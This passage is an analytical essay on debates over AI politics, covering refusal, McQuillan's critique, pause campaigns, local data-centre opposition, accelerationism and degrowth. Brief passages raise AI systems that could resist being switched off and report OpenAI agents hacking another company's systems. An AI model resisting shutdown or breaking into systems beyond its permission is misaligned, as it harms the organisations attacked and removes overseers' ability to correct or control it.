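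The strongest argument for rejecting AI holds whether or not the models understand anything. An employer can use a mediocre system to cut pay and have the remaining staff correct its mistakes, which is what the Hollywood writers struck to prevent. Companies also trained their models on other people's books and pictures without asking. An American judge accepted part of this complaint in 2025, ruling that training on books could be lawful but keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion.

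Refusers also object to data centres' pollution and electricity use. Waging Nonviolence (2026) reports that nitrogen dioxide levels rose by 9% in Boxtown, a black neighbourhood of Memphis, less than two years after xAI built a gas-powered data centre there. Gas turbines do emit nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates asthma, but a before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the rise the turbines caused. NationofChange's *10 reasons to resist AI* (2026) puts data centres' global electricity use in 2026 at nearly 1,050 terawatt-hours. That was the top of a range that the International Energy Agency published in early 2024, and the range included cryptocurrency mining. The agency later estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, and did not expect them to reach 945 until 2030.

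Refusers' claim that the technology doesn't work is weak. *I Am An AI Hater* (Moser, 2025) says that AI slows people down when they think it speeds them up, but this finding came from a trial of early-2025 tools, which today's agents far surpass. Moser is more persuasive in rejecting the custom that critics must first concede that AI will eventually be useful to somebody, since governments were right to ban leaded petrol even though it was useful.

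The journalist Brian Merchant, in *On Refusing AI*, thinks protesters have moved from attacking the faults of particular products to asking "do we want AI to exist in this space at all?" Refusal is uncommon as a personal habit, since ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by October 2025. Refusal has more effect when a school, a union or a publisher keeps AI out of its own work.

### Is AI authoritarian whoever owns it?

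Dan McQuillan, who teaches creative and social computing at Goldsmiths, University of London, doubts that better owners would help. His 2022 book *Resisting AI* bases its argument on how machine learning works. A program compares a person with past cases and produces a score, which an institution uses to decide who gets a loan, a benefit payment or a visit from the police. Because the program predicts the future from the past, people who have already done badly tend to get the worst scores, and the officials who act on the scores never have to meet them.

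McQuillan thinks that removing bias from the data, as many researchers try to do, misses the point, because bureaucracies already use rigid rules to limit the prejudices of their staff. He thinks the distortion that nobody can undo is the "distance and abstraction" that AI shares with bureaucracy. Working Library's *Resisting AI*, a set of notes on the book, adds that he doesn't consider AI fascist in itself, only highly suited to fascist aims.

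The Dutch childcare benefits scandal fits his argument well. The tax authority used a program that scored claims for risk and counted foreign nationality against the claimant. Officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. Removing nationality from the program would have made it fairer, but officials would still have suspected people because they resembled other suspects.

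In *Resisting the Techno-Fascist Takeover*, McQuillan sees DOGE, the cost-cutting office that Elon Musk led for Donald Trump in 2025, as an example of the turn he had warned of. ProPublica reported that a program written for DOGE looked for veterans' health contracts to cancel by reading only the first few pages of each. It valued about a thousand of them at $34 million each, although some were worth only $35,000.

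Australia's government did similar harm without machine learning. Between 2015 and 2019, its "robodebt" scheme unlawfully demanded money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients, based on a crude average of their yearly income. McQuillan could reply that this proves his point about bureaucracy, but then getting rid of AI would not fix the problem. A right to an explanation, a human decision and an appeal would help against harm from both AI and bureaucracy.

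His argument also fits scoring systems better than other kinds of AI. A tenants' federation that drafts complaints with an open-weight model, for example, is using AI against a distant institution. Stürmer and Carrigan (2023) similarly find in their review, *Resisting AI*, that the book lacks the detailed technical analysis needed to support its claims about society.

McQuillan proposes "decomputing", which means cutting back computation instead of redirecting it, and letting assemblies of workers and local people decide what to do. His *AI, Decomputing and the Interregnum* (2026) treats the rush to build data centres as both aggressive politics and a seizure of energy. Another reviewer of *Resisting AI* found the programme more optimistic than well grounded, because such assemblies have achieved little in recent years and cooperative platforms have struggled against venture-backed competitors.

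### Stopping the most advanced systems

Many campaigners for a pause in AI development like the technology and hope it will cure diseases. Their best argument is that some mistakes with AI may be impossible to correct. Voters can reverse a bad tax or buy back a railway, but they may get no second chance with a system that is more capable than people and can resist being switched off. If so, the technoprogressive plan to govern AI democratically would fail with the systems it most needed to control.

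Events in 2026 strengthened this case. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, recalls that swarms of OpenAI's agents hacked into another company's systems in July. Hendrix (2026), in *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?*, mentions an earlier attack by OpenAI's agents that came to light in September. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". The public wants more control, though not necessarily a halt. In a summer survey described in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026), 68% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

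Barrett calls the executives' apocalyptic talk misdirection, because they speak as if they were passive witnesses to a danger they are creating. That is a good reason to distrust them, but the danger could still be real, and the campaign group PauseAI had been asking for a halt since 2023. China is a harder problem, because a pause would probably need a treaty with inspectors. Two days after Amodei's essay appeared, *Chinese Government Dismisses Tech Billionaire Calls for an AI Slowdown as "Fear-Mongering"* (Wilkins, 2026) reported Beijing's curt response.

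Technoprogressives can support a pause in AI development. Hughes comes close to supporting one, since he wants the democratic state to decide whether self-willed AI should exist. But technoprogressives would object to a pause if the companies set its length and terms themselves.

### Residents against data centres

Opponents of data centres have stopped more building in 2026 than any other critics of AI. Public opposition delayed or blocked at least 75 American projects, worth $130 billion, between January and March, according to Fortune's *Data center opposition goes national despite only 8 percent living near one* (2026). By August more than 530 counties and towns had restricted or banned data centres, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). Maine's legislature passed the first statewide moratorium, but the governor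 vetoed it.

Polls put local opposition to data centres anywhere from 46% to about 75%. In a March Gallup poll, 71% of Americans opposed a data centre in their area and 48% opposed it strongly (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). An August poll of 2,045 registered voters for Heatmap Pro found three-quarters opposed. *Data centers are Americans’ least favored development, poll finds* (Route Fifty, 2026) reports the lowest figure, with 46% against and 26% in favour. That survey asked about ten kinds of development, and people may find it easier to stay neutral about one item in a list. Data centres still came last, behind power plants, which had 35% support.

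Opposition to data centres may be growing separately from opinions about AI. The Annenberg survey found that local opposition rose from 49% to 61% in four months, while the share who wanted more regulation of AI did not change. Someone who uses a chatbot every day can still object to a data centre's diesel generators across the road.

The residents' best argument is that they put up with the noise, the exhaust and the strain on water and power supplies, while most of the profits go elsewhere. A finished data centre also employs few people for its size. According to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026), Trump replied that communities that block data centres are choosing poverty. Data centres do bring some counties a lot of tax revenue, but a poor county that needs the money has little bargaining power. If every well-organised town says no, companies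 will build where people have least power to object. Technoprogressives therefore have a reason to want national rules as well as local vetoes.

### What the Luddites wanted

Hughes named his "Luddite Trap" after the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machinery between 1811 and 1816 and signed threatening letters with the name of a mythical leader, Ned Ludd. They were not generally afraid of machines. Nottinghamshire's stocking-makers had used knitting frames for two centuries. They objected to employers who made shoddy stockings on wide frames, hired people without apprenticeships or paid less than the customary rate, and often spared the frames of employers who did none of these things.

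The Luddites turned to sabotage after years of petitions and negotiation, as Overland's review of Merchant's history *Blood in the Machine* recounts. Yorkshire's cloth-finishers had asked Parliament to enforce old laws against machinery, but Parliament repealed those laws in 1809. In 1812 the House of Commons passed a bill to regulate the stocking trade, and the Lords rejected it. That year Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, and in January 1813 the authorities at York hanged seventeen men.

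Merchant sums up Luddism as "questioning who machinery serves" in Current Affairs' *Why You Should Be a Luddite* (2024). This describes the stocking-makers well, but the Yorkshire finishers wanted to get rid of the shearing frame itself, because it did their job. The Canary argues instead that workers who raged at the machines failed to seize control of them. But unions were illegal until 1824 and hardly any workers could vote, so they had no lawful way to take control. A technoprogressive in 1812 would probably have backed the stocking-makers' bill to regulate the trade, which left people free to use the frames.

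### Is the left missing out on AI?

Hughes thinks the left embraced technology until nuclear weapons and postmodern theory turned it against progress after the Second World War. This history is too simple, since the socialist William Morris had already imagined a happy England with very little machinery in 1890. But Hughes's warning that the left is leaving hope to the billionaires doesn't depend on this history.

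The journalist Dan Kagan-Kans made a more detailed charge in *The left is missing out on AI*, published in Transformer in February 2026. He quoted The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and n+1 playing down chatbots as machines that predict words or rearrange old text. He compared this to climate-change denial, which also treats a plausible description of a mechanism as proof that its effects are small. n+1 had predicted in autumn 2025 that progress would stall, a few weeks before three much stronger models came out. Kagan-Kans argued that people who expect the bubble to burst see no need to regulate AI or prepare for it. He also cited a survey in which 44% of Republican political consultants used AI at work every day, compared with 28% of Democratic ones.

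Merchant replied in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate* (2026) that polls show Americans are more worried than enthusiastic about AI, local coalitions are stopping data centres, and the public cheered the striking actors and writers. He gave the left much of the credit for the arguments behind these successes, including those about labour, energy and the use of artists' work. He was right about public opinion, but some of the victories he cited were incomplete. California's governor, for example, had vetoed the No Robo Bosses Act in October 2025. Merchant later told the Carnegie Endowment that most critics who call AI useless still take it seriously, because managers are adopting it.

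Catherine Bracy, in *The Critics are Right*, mostly sides with Kagan-Kans, although her organisation, TechEquity, leads a coalition of more than 40 Californian groups that does the kind of work Merchant praises. She attributes much of the public's hostility to the industry's own conduct, and thinks that the left talks about "algorithmic bias" while the right talks about children, work and what it means to be human. She was impressed by a conference on "Pro-Human AI" whose guests ranged from supporters of Bernie Sanders to supporters of Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. She thinks the left still has no story about what AI could be if people got it right.

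Kagan-Kans is right about the technology and Merchant about the public mood. Bracy's point matters most for technoprogressives, because hostility is enough to block a data centre but not to win public ownership of one.

### Harm now and control later

People who reject AI suspect that the promise of democratic control is another excuse for the harm it does now. In *Why left-wing parties are not pushing for GenAI*, Nicolas Kayser-Bril argues that any productivity gains can't be separated from the damage that comes with them. He suggests that public ownership of generative AI would be more like owning nuclear waste than nuclear energy.

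A technoprogressive who says that AI will serve everyone once the public owns it is asking people to wait, but people in Boxtown are breathing the exhaust now, and nobody has set a date for making AI a public utility. Companies make a similar promise. Resilience's *Beyond AI Futurism* (2025) describes how they dismiss today's ecological damage by promising a superintelligence that will solve the crises it makes worse.

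This is a good objection to building first and democratising later, but a weaker one to making public control a condition of building. Refusal also has limits, since open-weight models are already in circulation. In *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough* (2026), the programmer and transhumanist Alice Cecile tells "AI haters" that they are fighting for the same cause, but that nobody can uninvent AI or boycott it out of existence. Even something harmful, like nuclear waste, needs a responsible public owner once it exists.

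### Anti-AI people who want automation

Zhao Levi's *Anti-AI Manifesto* (2026), a June letter to the Marxist magazine Cosmonaut, opposes the AI industry rather than the technology itself. Levi wants workers to own AI collectively and thinks that, under socialism, it could eventually abolish labour. Levi dismisses both blanket rejection of AI and individual boycotts, and defines being anti-AI as rejecting the idea that capitalism's expansion through AI is "desirable or inevitable".

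Levi and Hughes therefore disagree more about politics than about machines. Hughes wants to regulate capitalism, but Levi wants to end it and accepts that this may take violence. Levi has also publicly changed position. According to Chapman's *AI Socialism* (2026), Levi admitted in September that the manifesto had announced an answer before any organisation existed to debate it, and proposed a working group within the Democratic Socialists of America.

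Chapman, who prefers the name "AI socialism", criticises Levi's idea of a single democratic "caretaker" system that would do most necessary work, because people would struggle to inspect its errors or leave if one organisation ran it. He would instead spread control among workplace councils, local juries and competing public laboratories. The Marxist McLean takes a similar position in *Capitalist AI*, supporting the Luddites against AI under capitalism but not an "anti-technology stance".

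Technoprogressives can also support outright bans. Carrico's advice to judge particular outcomes instead of "technology" allows this, and democratic control of technology has to include the power to prohibit it. Since February 2025 the European Union has banned most AI used to infer employees' emotions at work, and a technoprogressive could welcome the ban without opposing AI in hospitals.

Whether better ownership would make AI acceptable separates the positions more clearly than the label "anti-AI". Levi and Hughes think it would, and McQuillan thinks it would not. Most people who refuse AI think better ownership would not make generative AI acceptable, though Bender accepts narrow tools such as spell-checkers. Ownership hardly matters to people who fear losing control of AI, or to those kept awake by noise from a nearby data centre.

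### One campus in Ohio

A campus that the developer SB Energy plans for OpenAI in southern Ohio illustrates the practical differences. MINT Research's *Regulation, Institutions, and Political Economy* (2026) describes the federal review. The first phase would open in 2028 and need 800 megawatts. Running constantly, it would use about 7 terawatt-hours a year, as much as some 670,000 American homes. Later phases depend partly on a new 9.2-gigawatt gas plant. At 80% of capacity, the plant would emit roughly 24 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, more than a tenth of Ohio's present emissions.

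Officials chose a shorter environmental assessment over a full impact statement and aim to finish it by 23 December 2026. It covers a wetlands permit for the campus, while the gas plant, air pollution and grid connection need separate approvals. Each group would probably make different demands.

| Position | What its supporters would ask for | Could the campus go ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Rejection of the permits, and an account of what the computing is for | No |
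| McQuillan | A local assembly to decide on other uses for the land and power | No |
| Pause campaigns | Inspections, and a ban on training more advanced models there | Yes, to run existing models |
| Local opposition | A full study that includes the gas plant, and protection from higher bills | For some residents, on those terms |
| Technoprogressivism | Clean power, a public stake, computing time for public use, and a local right to refuse | Yes, on those terms |

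Technoprogressives have the longest list of demands, so theirs is the easiest for a company to accept only in part. OpenAI could give a university a few free computing hours at little cost and keep its control intact. Technoprogressives would have the bargaining power to demand more if residents were ready to block the site, so the two groups have a practical reason to work together even if they want different outcomes.

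Technoprogressives should agree most with the refusers about the gas plant. The chips will be out of date within several years, and a later government could buy the buildings or change their use. A gas plant usually runs for thirty years or more, and a change of ownership will not undo its past emissions.

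## How does technoprogressivism differ from accelerationism?

Most accelerationists would want the Ohio campus built but would disagree about who should own it. Those who trust the free market would let OpenAI and its developer build as fast as investors will fund them, and would see the federal review as an obstacle. Those on the left would want the public to take over such machines. The critic Benjamin Noys coined the word "accelerationism" for a tendency he disliked, and some of the people he criticised then adopted it. Noys (2025) observes in *The Corpse of Accelerationism* that far-right attackers who hope to provoke social collapse now use it too. They share little but the name with the philosophers and investors.

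### Nick Land and the left accelerationists

Nick Land taught philosophy at the University of Warwick in the 1990s. In his essay *Meltdown* (1994) he treated capitalism and computing as a single runaway process, and wrote that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future". He saw no reason to resist. His view of technology is an extreme form of technological determinism, and it leaves voters nothing to decide. In *The Dark Enlightenment* (2012) he also turned against democracy, and favoured governments run like companies, with residents free to leave but unable to vote. Land's influence in 2026 comes mostly through American engineers and investors who have borrowed his ideas.

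Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek answered Land from the left in *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics* (2013). They thought Land had confused speed with acceleration. In their view, capitalism moves quickly but only towards profit, and they wanted a society that could also choose its direction. They argued that capitalism was holding technology back, because companies fought over patents and made slightly better gadgets while working hours stayed long. They called the existing infrastructure a "springboard" to a society after capitalism, and wanted the left to reprogram it instead of smashing it. In *Inventing the Future* (2015), they demanded full automation, a shorter working week, a basic income and an end to the work ethic.

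The left branch has since faded as a movement. Williams and Srnicek mostly avoided the word "accelerationism" in their book because people understood it in too many ways, and by 2025 Noys found few on the left who still claimed it. Srnicek now studies who controls the machines. According to *AI interregnum* (2026), Radical Philosophy's review of his book *Silicon Empires*, he puts Nvidia's share of the market for graphics processors, the chips that run AI, at up to 92%, and the combined cloud market share of Amazon, Google and Microsoft at about 64%. Many more companies make models and applications, but they depend on those suppliers. In The Blockchain Socialist's *AI, Empire, and the Left's Missing Voice w/ Nick Srnicek*, he argued that AI is consolidating the power of the biggest technology companies instead of disrupting it. His figures make the 2013 programme look harder to carry out,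 because a left-wing government in most countries would be renting these platforms and could not reprogram them.

### Effective accelerationism and Andreessen

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began in 2022 among pseudonymous AI enthusiasts in San Francisco. Its best-known advocate, "Beff Jezos", is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who now runs the company Extropic. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, the founders started from physics, arguing that matter tends to arrange itself in ways that capture more energy and turn it into entropy, and that life and intelligence are examples of this. They described companies and states as larger organisms of the same kind, and capitalism as a form of intelligence because it moves resources to the organisms that use them best. They concluded that regulating a new technology reduces the variety on which progress depends. They described their aim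 as following the "will of the universe".

Even if the physics is right, it doesn't show what people should do. A forest fire also turns stored energy into entropy very quickly, but that is no reason to start one. The founders' better argument is that officials see only part of a complicated economy and act on simple models of it, and their mistakes spread to everyone below them.

Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the venture capital firm a16z, brought similar ideas to a much wider public. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) took the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land, but unlike Land he expected the machine to serve people. He claimed that more technology can solve any material problem and that markets are the best way to produce that technology. He rejected a basic income because it would turn people into "zoo animals to be farmed by the state". On 1 January 2026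 his firm reposted Ben Horowitz's 2023 interview with him about the manifesto (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023), so he has probably not changed his mind.

Andreessen called techno-optimism "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy", but he took a political side by listing socialism, central planning and "tech ethics" among his enemies. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* traces the claim to be apolitical to "up wing" thought, which treats technology as a way past all political quarrels and now has great influence in the American government.

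### Buterin's defensive version

In November 2023, Vitalik Buterin, who founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a third way called "d/acc", where the "d" stands for defensive, decentralised and democratic. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, both Andreessen and an account that campaigns against extinction from AI recommended the essay. In *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, Buterin (2025) wrote that he wanted to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, without giving more power to a central authority.

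He illustrated this with an imaginary epidemic in 2042. Sewage monitoring gives early warning, and pocket devices detect the virus in the air. Buildings already have strong air filters, and hospitals can make a vaccine from published instructions. Sixty per cent of people take simple precautions, and the outbreak dies away without anyone ordering a lockdown. But a landlord who pays for clean air mostly protects other people, so markets will supply too little of it. Governments would probably have to require filters in building codes or pay for them, and technoprogressives would accept either.

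Buterin has since grown more worried about AI. In February 2026 he warned against the "unchecked speed" of work on artificial general intelligence (Coinspeaker, 2026). Two months later he debated Verdon on an a16z podcast, *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), where the two disagreed over whether anyone can steer AI.

| | Who steers? | How fast? | Who gets the gains? | Do markets correct harm unaided? |
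|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Nobody | As fast as possible | Capital itself | Harm to people doesn't count |
| Left accelerationism | A planning authority under collective control | Faster than capitalism allows | Everyone, through automation and a basic income | No |
| e/acc and Andreessen | Buyers, sellers and founders | As fast as possible | Owners, and consumers through lower prices | Yes |
| Buterin | Many dispersed people and groups | Fast for defence, slower for dangerous AI | Anyone who can use open tools | No |
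| Technoprogressivism | Accountable democratic institutions | It depends on the technology | Everyone, through public services, shares and a basic income | No |

### What separates the left accelerationists from technoprogressives

Left accelerationists and technoprogressives hold nearly the same views on markets and on who should benefit from technology. Williams and Srnicek wrote that technology is necessary but "never sufficient without socio-political action", and Carrico took the same position in 2005. Both camps want to keep the machines, change what they are used for and pay people a basic income.

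The two differ over capitalism. Williams and Srnicek thought the conditions that made post-war social democracy possible had gone for good, and they wanted to leave capitalism behind. Hughes calls technoprogressivism an updated social democracy and takes Europe as his model. The difference matters less in practice than in theory, because a government that taxed AI companies heavily and took half their shares would be well on the way to something both could support.

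A bigger difference is how the two movements understand democracy. Williams and Srnicek wanted to stop privileging "democracy-as-process", gave secrecy and exclusion a place in politics, and defined real democracy by its goal, "collective self-mastery". They wanted central authority to be under collective control, but did not explain how people could remove leaders who falsely claimed to be pursuing that goal. They quoted Lenin on the need for a state that holds tens of millions of people to a single standard of production. Hughes lists Leninism among the left's outdated ideas and calls it disastrous.

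Chile's Cybersyn, Williams and Srnicek's favourite example, shows why procedures matter. They praised it for building a democratic platform into its technology, although most Chilean workers never knew it existed. Cybersyn seems democratic only if it is judged by its aims rather than by whether workers could change anything. German works councils have done more for workers facing new machines, and they depend on the kind of local, procedural rights that Williams and Srnicek's accelerationist manifesto treats as a distraction.

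### A "dangerous lie"?

Hughes applies the phrase "dangerous lie" only to the market accelerationists' belief that innovation for profit needs no outside correction. He thinks that without regulation and popular pressure, innovation concentrates power, widens inequality and risks catastrophe. "Lie" is too strong a word for a belief that many people hold sincerely, and Hughes goes too far when he says innovation has these effects "inevitably". Mobile phones, for example, spread to billions of poor people largely because companies wanted to sell them.

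Andreessen's best evidence is an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that inventors keep about 2% of the value their inventions create. The other 98% goes to society, mostly because rivals copy the invention and prices fall. Andreessen concludes that innovation in a market is "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio".

But Nordhaus's figure is an average for American business in the second half of the twentieth century, and "society" can mean very different people. The tomato harvester created enough value to compensate the pickers who lost their jobs, but nobody paid them. The figure also depends on rivals being able to copy innovations. Andreessen wrote that "markets prevent monopolies and cartels", which is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's 92% market share.

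Andreessen was also too confident about jobs. He argued that comparative advantage, the principle that even someone worse at everything can gain by specialising and trading, guarantees high employment however good machines become. But the principle doesn't guarantee that the work people can still sell will pay enough to live on. If an AI system does a bookkeeper's work for 50 cents an hour, an employer won't pay a human much more than that for the same work. Andreessen now seems less sure. Rossi MacDermant (2026), in *Anti-Social Labor and The Fight for Technoprogressive Futures*, quotes him suggesting that venture capital may be one of the last jobs left to people "when the AIs are doing everything else". If so, his objection to a basic income has lost its main support, because most people would have no useful work for it to distract them from.

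Andreessen's position is milder than Hughes suggests in one respect, because Andreessen saw no conflict between profits and a welfare system that protects vulnerable people, and thought markets were the way to pay for it. He therefore disagrees with social democrats about the size of the welfare state and who controls industry, but not about whether to help vulnerable people.

### Does democratic control cost lives?

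Accelerationists reply that democratic control makes things worse because it takes time, and people die waiting for a treatment or a safer machine. Andreessen wrote that preventable deaths caused by slowing AI down are "a form of murder". They also argue that rules tend to favour large companies, which can afford lawyers and help write the rules, while start-ups can't. Elected politicians, in this view, have strong reasons to avoid a visible disaster but little reason to count the people a missing technology might have saved.

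His strongest example is nuclear power. He blamed its failure to spread on the precautionary principle, and called this perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in the West in his lifetime. Under that principle, people hold back a technology until they have good evidence that it is safe.

Germany provides a test. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the government closed eight reactors, and in June the Bundestag voted by 513 to 79 to phase out the rest. Nuclear output fell from about 141 terawatt-hours in 2010 to about 100 in 2012. By a widely used European estimate, coal power kills about 25 people per terawatt-hour, mainly through air pollution, and nuclear power far fewer than one, even counting Chernobyl. If coal had replaced all the missing power, about 1,000 more people would have died each year (41 × 25). The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated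 how power plants would have run without the closures and calculated about 1,100 extra deaths a year.

An elected parliament voted by a large majority for a decision that probably led to thousands of deaths over the following years. Jarvis and his colleagues concluded that the benefits, a lower risk of an accident and less waste, were worth much less than the harm. Technoprogressives can't dismiss the case by blaming corporate lobbying, because the decision was popular.

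But these people died of coal smoke, which the market had not curbed because coal plants' owners, like the steamboat owners before them, did not have to pay for the deaths they caused. Regulation has saved far more lives from the same smoke. In 2011 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act would prevent 230,000 early deaths in 2020. The agency was judging its own work, but even a tenth of that number would be about twenty times the German toll, in a country with about four times as many people. Andreessen is right that officials should count the harm done by refusing a technology, but the record on air pollution shows that they also need the power to refuse one.

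Nobody has decades of accident records for AI. About 60 million people die each year. If AI eventually prevented one death in a hundred, a year's delay would lead to about 600,000 deaths that AI could have prevented. A catastrophe that wiped out humanity would kill more than 8 billion people. On those figures, a year's delay would on average save more lives than it lost if it cut the chance of such a catastrophe by more than about one in 14,000. That is a small reduction, so the argument depends less on how much good AI will do than on whether a delay would make it safer at all. It might not, if researchers made no use of the time or if a less careful rival caught up.

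Buterin worries more about bad rules than most supporters of regulation do. In 2024 California's legislature passed a safety bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train, but the governor vetoed it. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained a strong model for about $6 million. Buterin therefore prefers legal liability, under which people may act without asking permission but must pay for the harm they cause. He would put most of the responsibility on users, because they decide what an AI system does.

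Liability would answer much of the complaint about delay, and a technoprogressive could accept it for ordinary harms. But a tenants' federation can't judge a model's hidden faults as well as the company that trained it, so the company should bear more responsibility than Buterin suggests. Liability also does little about armies, as he admits, and nobody could collect damages after a catastrophe. For catastrophic risks, he has proposed giving international bodies the means to cut the world's AI computing power by 90% or more for a year or two. This would be a much bigger intervention than most technoprogressives have asked for, and it puts him far from Andreessen.

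Even the capture argument is weaker than it looks, because companies can capture a government through its spending as well as its rules. The industry depends heavily on government, whatever its manifestos recommend. Public Seminar (2026), reviewing *Silicon Empires*, notes that companies building data centres need the state to secure minerals, grant tax breaks and override local opposition. According to Radical Philosophy, the arms company Anduril edged Microsoft out of a $22 billion military programme for augmented reality.

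### Left techno-optimism and degrowth

Some people on the left also want faster progress and are annoyed that the idea is now associated with the right. In March 2025 the science writer Leigh Phillips asked *Where Has the Left's Technological Audacity Gone?*, opening with the rise of e/acc. Phillips has argued for years that profit is a poor guide to useful invention. *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019), which Phillips wrote with Michal Rozworski, uses antibiotics as its example. Drug companies have largely stopped looking for new ones because a medicine that cures people in a fortnight, and that doctors keep in reserve, earns little. This is a good argument for public research, and technoprogressives apply it to anti-ageing drugs.

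Phillips's opponents support degrowth, meaning that they want rich countries to produce and consume less. Phillips and the geographer Matt Huber argued that a "politics of less" will not appeal to workers whose living standards are already falling. Kai Heron replied on the publisher Verso's website that degrowth offers a different and richer way of life, and that the whole world could not live as many workers in rich countries do without exceeding ecological limits. Parrique (2025), in *A response to Daniel Susskind*, distinguishes degrowth from a recession because it would be planned, democratic and confined to rich countries that use too much. He thinks defenders of growth have to prove their case, and prefers sufficiency to "speculative techno-optimism".

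The degrowthers are right that there are limits, as Andreessen's energy target illustrates. He wants to raise everyone to American levels of energy use and then multiply that by a thousand. An American uses energy at a rate of about 9 kilowatts, so 8 billion people would use about 72 terawatts, and a thousand times that is 72,000. Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts from the sun, so human activity would add 60% to that, and the planet would become uninhabitable even if every power station were clean. This is a reason to reject a thousandfold increase, but not to oppose doubling the energy supply of poor countries or replacing coal with solar panels.

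In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) apply degrowth and related ideas to AI. They worry less about e/acc's faith in technology than about its faith in markets, which they compare to running twenty-first-century technology with an eighteenth-century economy. They also warn of the rebound effect, in which a more efficient factory produces more instead of saving resources, so they want caps on total resource use. They would treat AI as a commons and favour systems that work as tools over ones that act on their own. Buterin also wants AI built as a tool, though he thinks growth is extremely good for humanity.

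Technoprogressives share these researchers' wish for democratic control and a basic income, and differ mainly over how much a rich country should produce. That disagreement is narrower than the slogans suggest, because a cap on carbon or mining would be compatible with cheaper medicine and more automation. Hughes's proposed "democratized abundance" needs some such cap to last.

### Has Silicon Valley turned authoritarian?

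Hughes uses "technofascism" for an ideology he attributes to Andreessen, Elon Musk and the investor Peter Thiel. He claims that they see democracy as an obstacle to making money, dream of private states under corporate monarchs, and have allied themselves with Trump's movement. His collaborator Rossi MacDermant uses the term even more freely, sometimes as if it meant "technocapitalist".

The evidence is strongest for Thiel, who wrote in 2009, "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible." Musk spent more than $250 million to help elect Trump in 2024 and urged Germans to vote for the far-right AfD. Andreessen also backed Trump in 2024. Public Seminar reports that in 2026 Alex Karp, the chief executive of the surveillance company Palantir, published a 22-point manifesto that treats the use of AI in war as inevitable.

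The evidence from Andreessen's manifesto is more doubtful. Current Affairs' *‘Techno-Optimism’ is Not Something You Should Believe In* (2023) points out that he approvingly uses Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, the Italian Futurist who helped write the Fascists' manifesto of 1919. Andreessen did rework a Marinetti passage about beauty and struggle without naming him there, and he included both Marinetti and Land in a list of 56 "patron saints". But the list also includes Ada Lovelace, Bertrand Russell and the left-leaning economist Brad DeLong. Borrowing a fascist's prose about machines is in poor taste, but it doesn't make Andreessen a fascist.

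Andreessen also denied the substance of the charge before it was made. He named "statism, authoritarianism" and central planning among his enemies, wrote that technology does not care about anyone's race, religion or sexuality, and wanted liberal democracies to be strong. Karp likewise presents Palantir's weapons work as a defence of democracy, and the founders of e/acc used Chinese-style surveillance as an example of control that would fail. These are statements of principle, and Andreessen made his before he endorsed Trump, so his conduct since then is better evidence than the manifesto.

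Srnicek separates the big technology companies, which he regards as fairly orthodox neoliberals, from a "new tech right" of smaller firms such as Palantir and Anduril. Views in this second group range from libertarian dreams of new states to open support for eugenics, and its members are united mainly by hostility to "woke" politics. They also have a commercial reason to be nationalist, because they depend on military contracts.

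"Authoritarian" fairly describes Land and, judging by that sentence, Thiel. "Oligarchic" fits most of the others better. They want companies to make decisions that voters might otherwise make, and they have supported a president who lets them, but they have not called for an end to elections. The difference affects what technoprogressives should do. Srnicek thinks the alliance between technology companies and the American state is fragile, partly because Nvidia wants to sell chips to China while start-ups such as OpenAI want to restrict those sales. A movement that called all of them fascists would find it harder to exploit that disagreement, or to win over an engineer who likes Andreessen's optimism but dislikes his politics.
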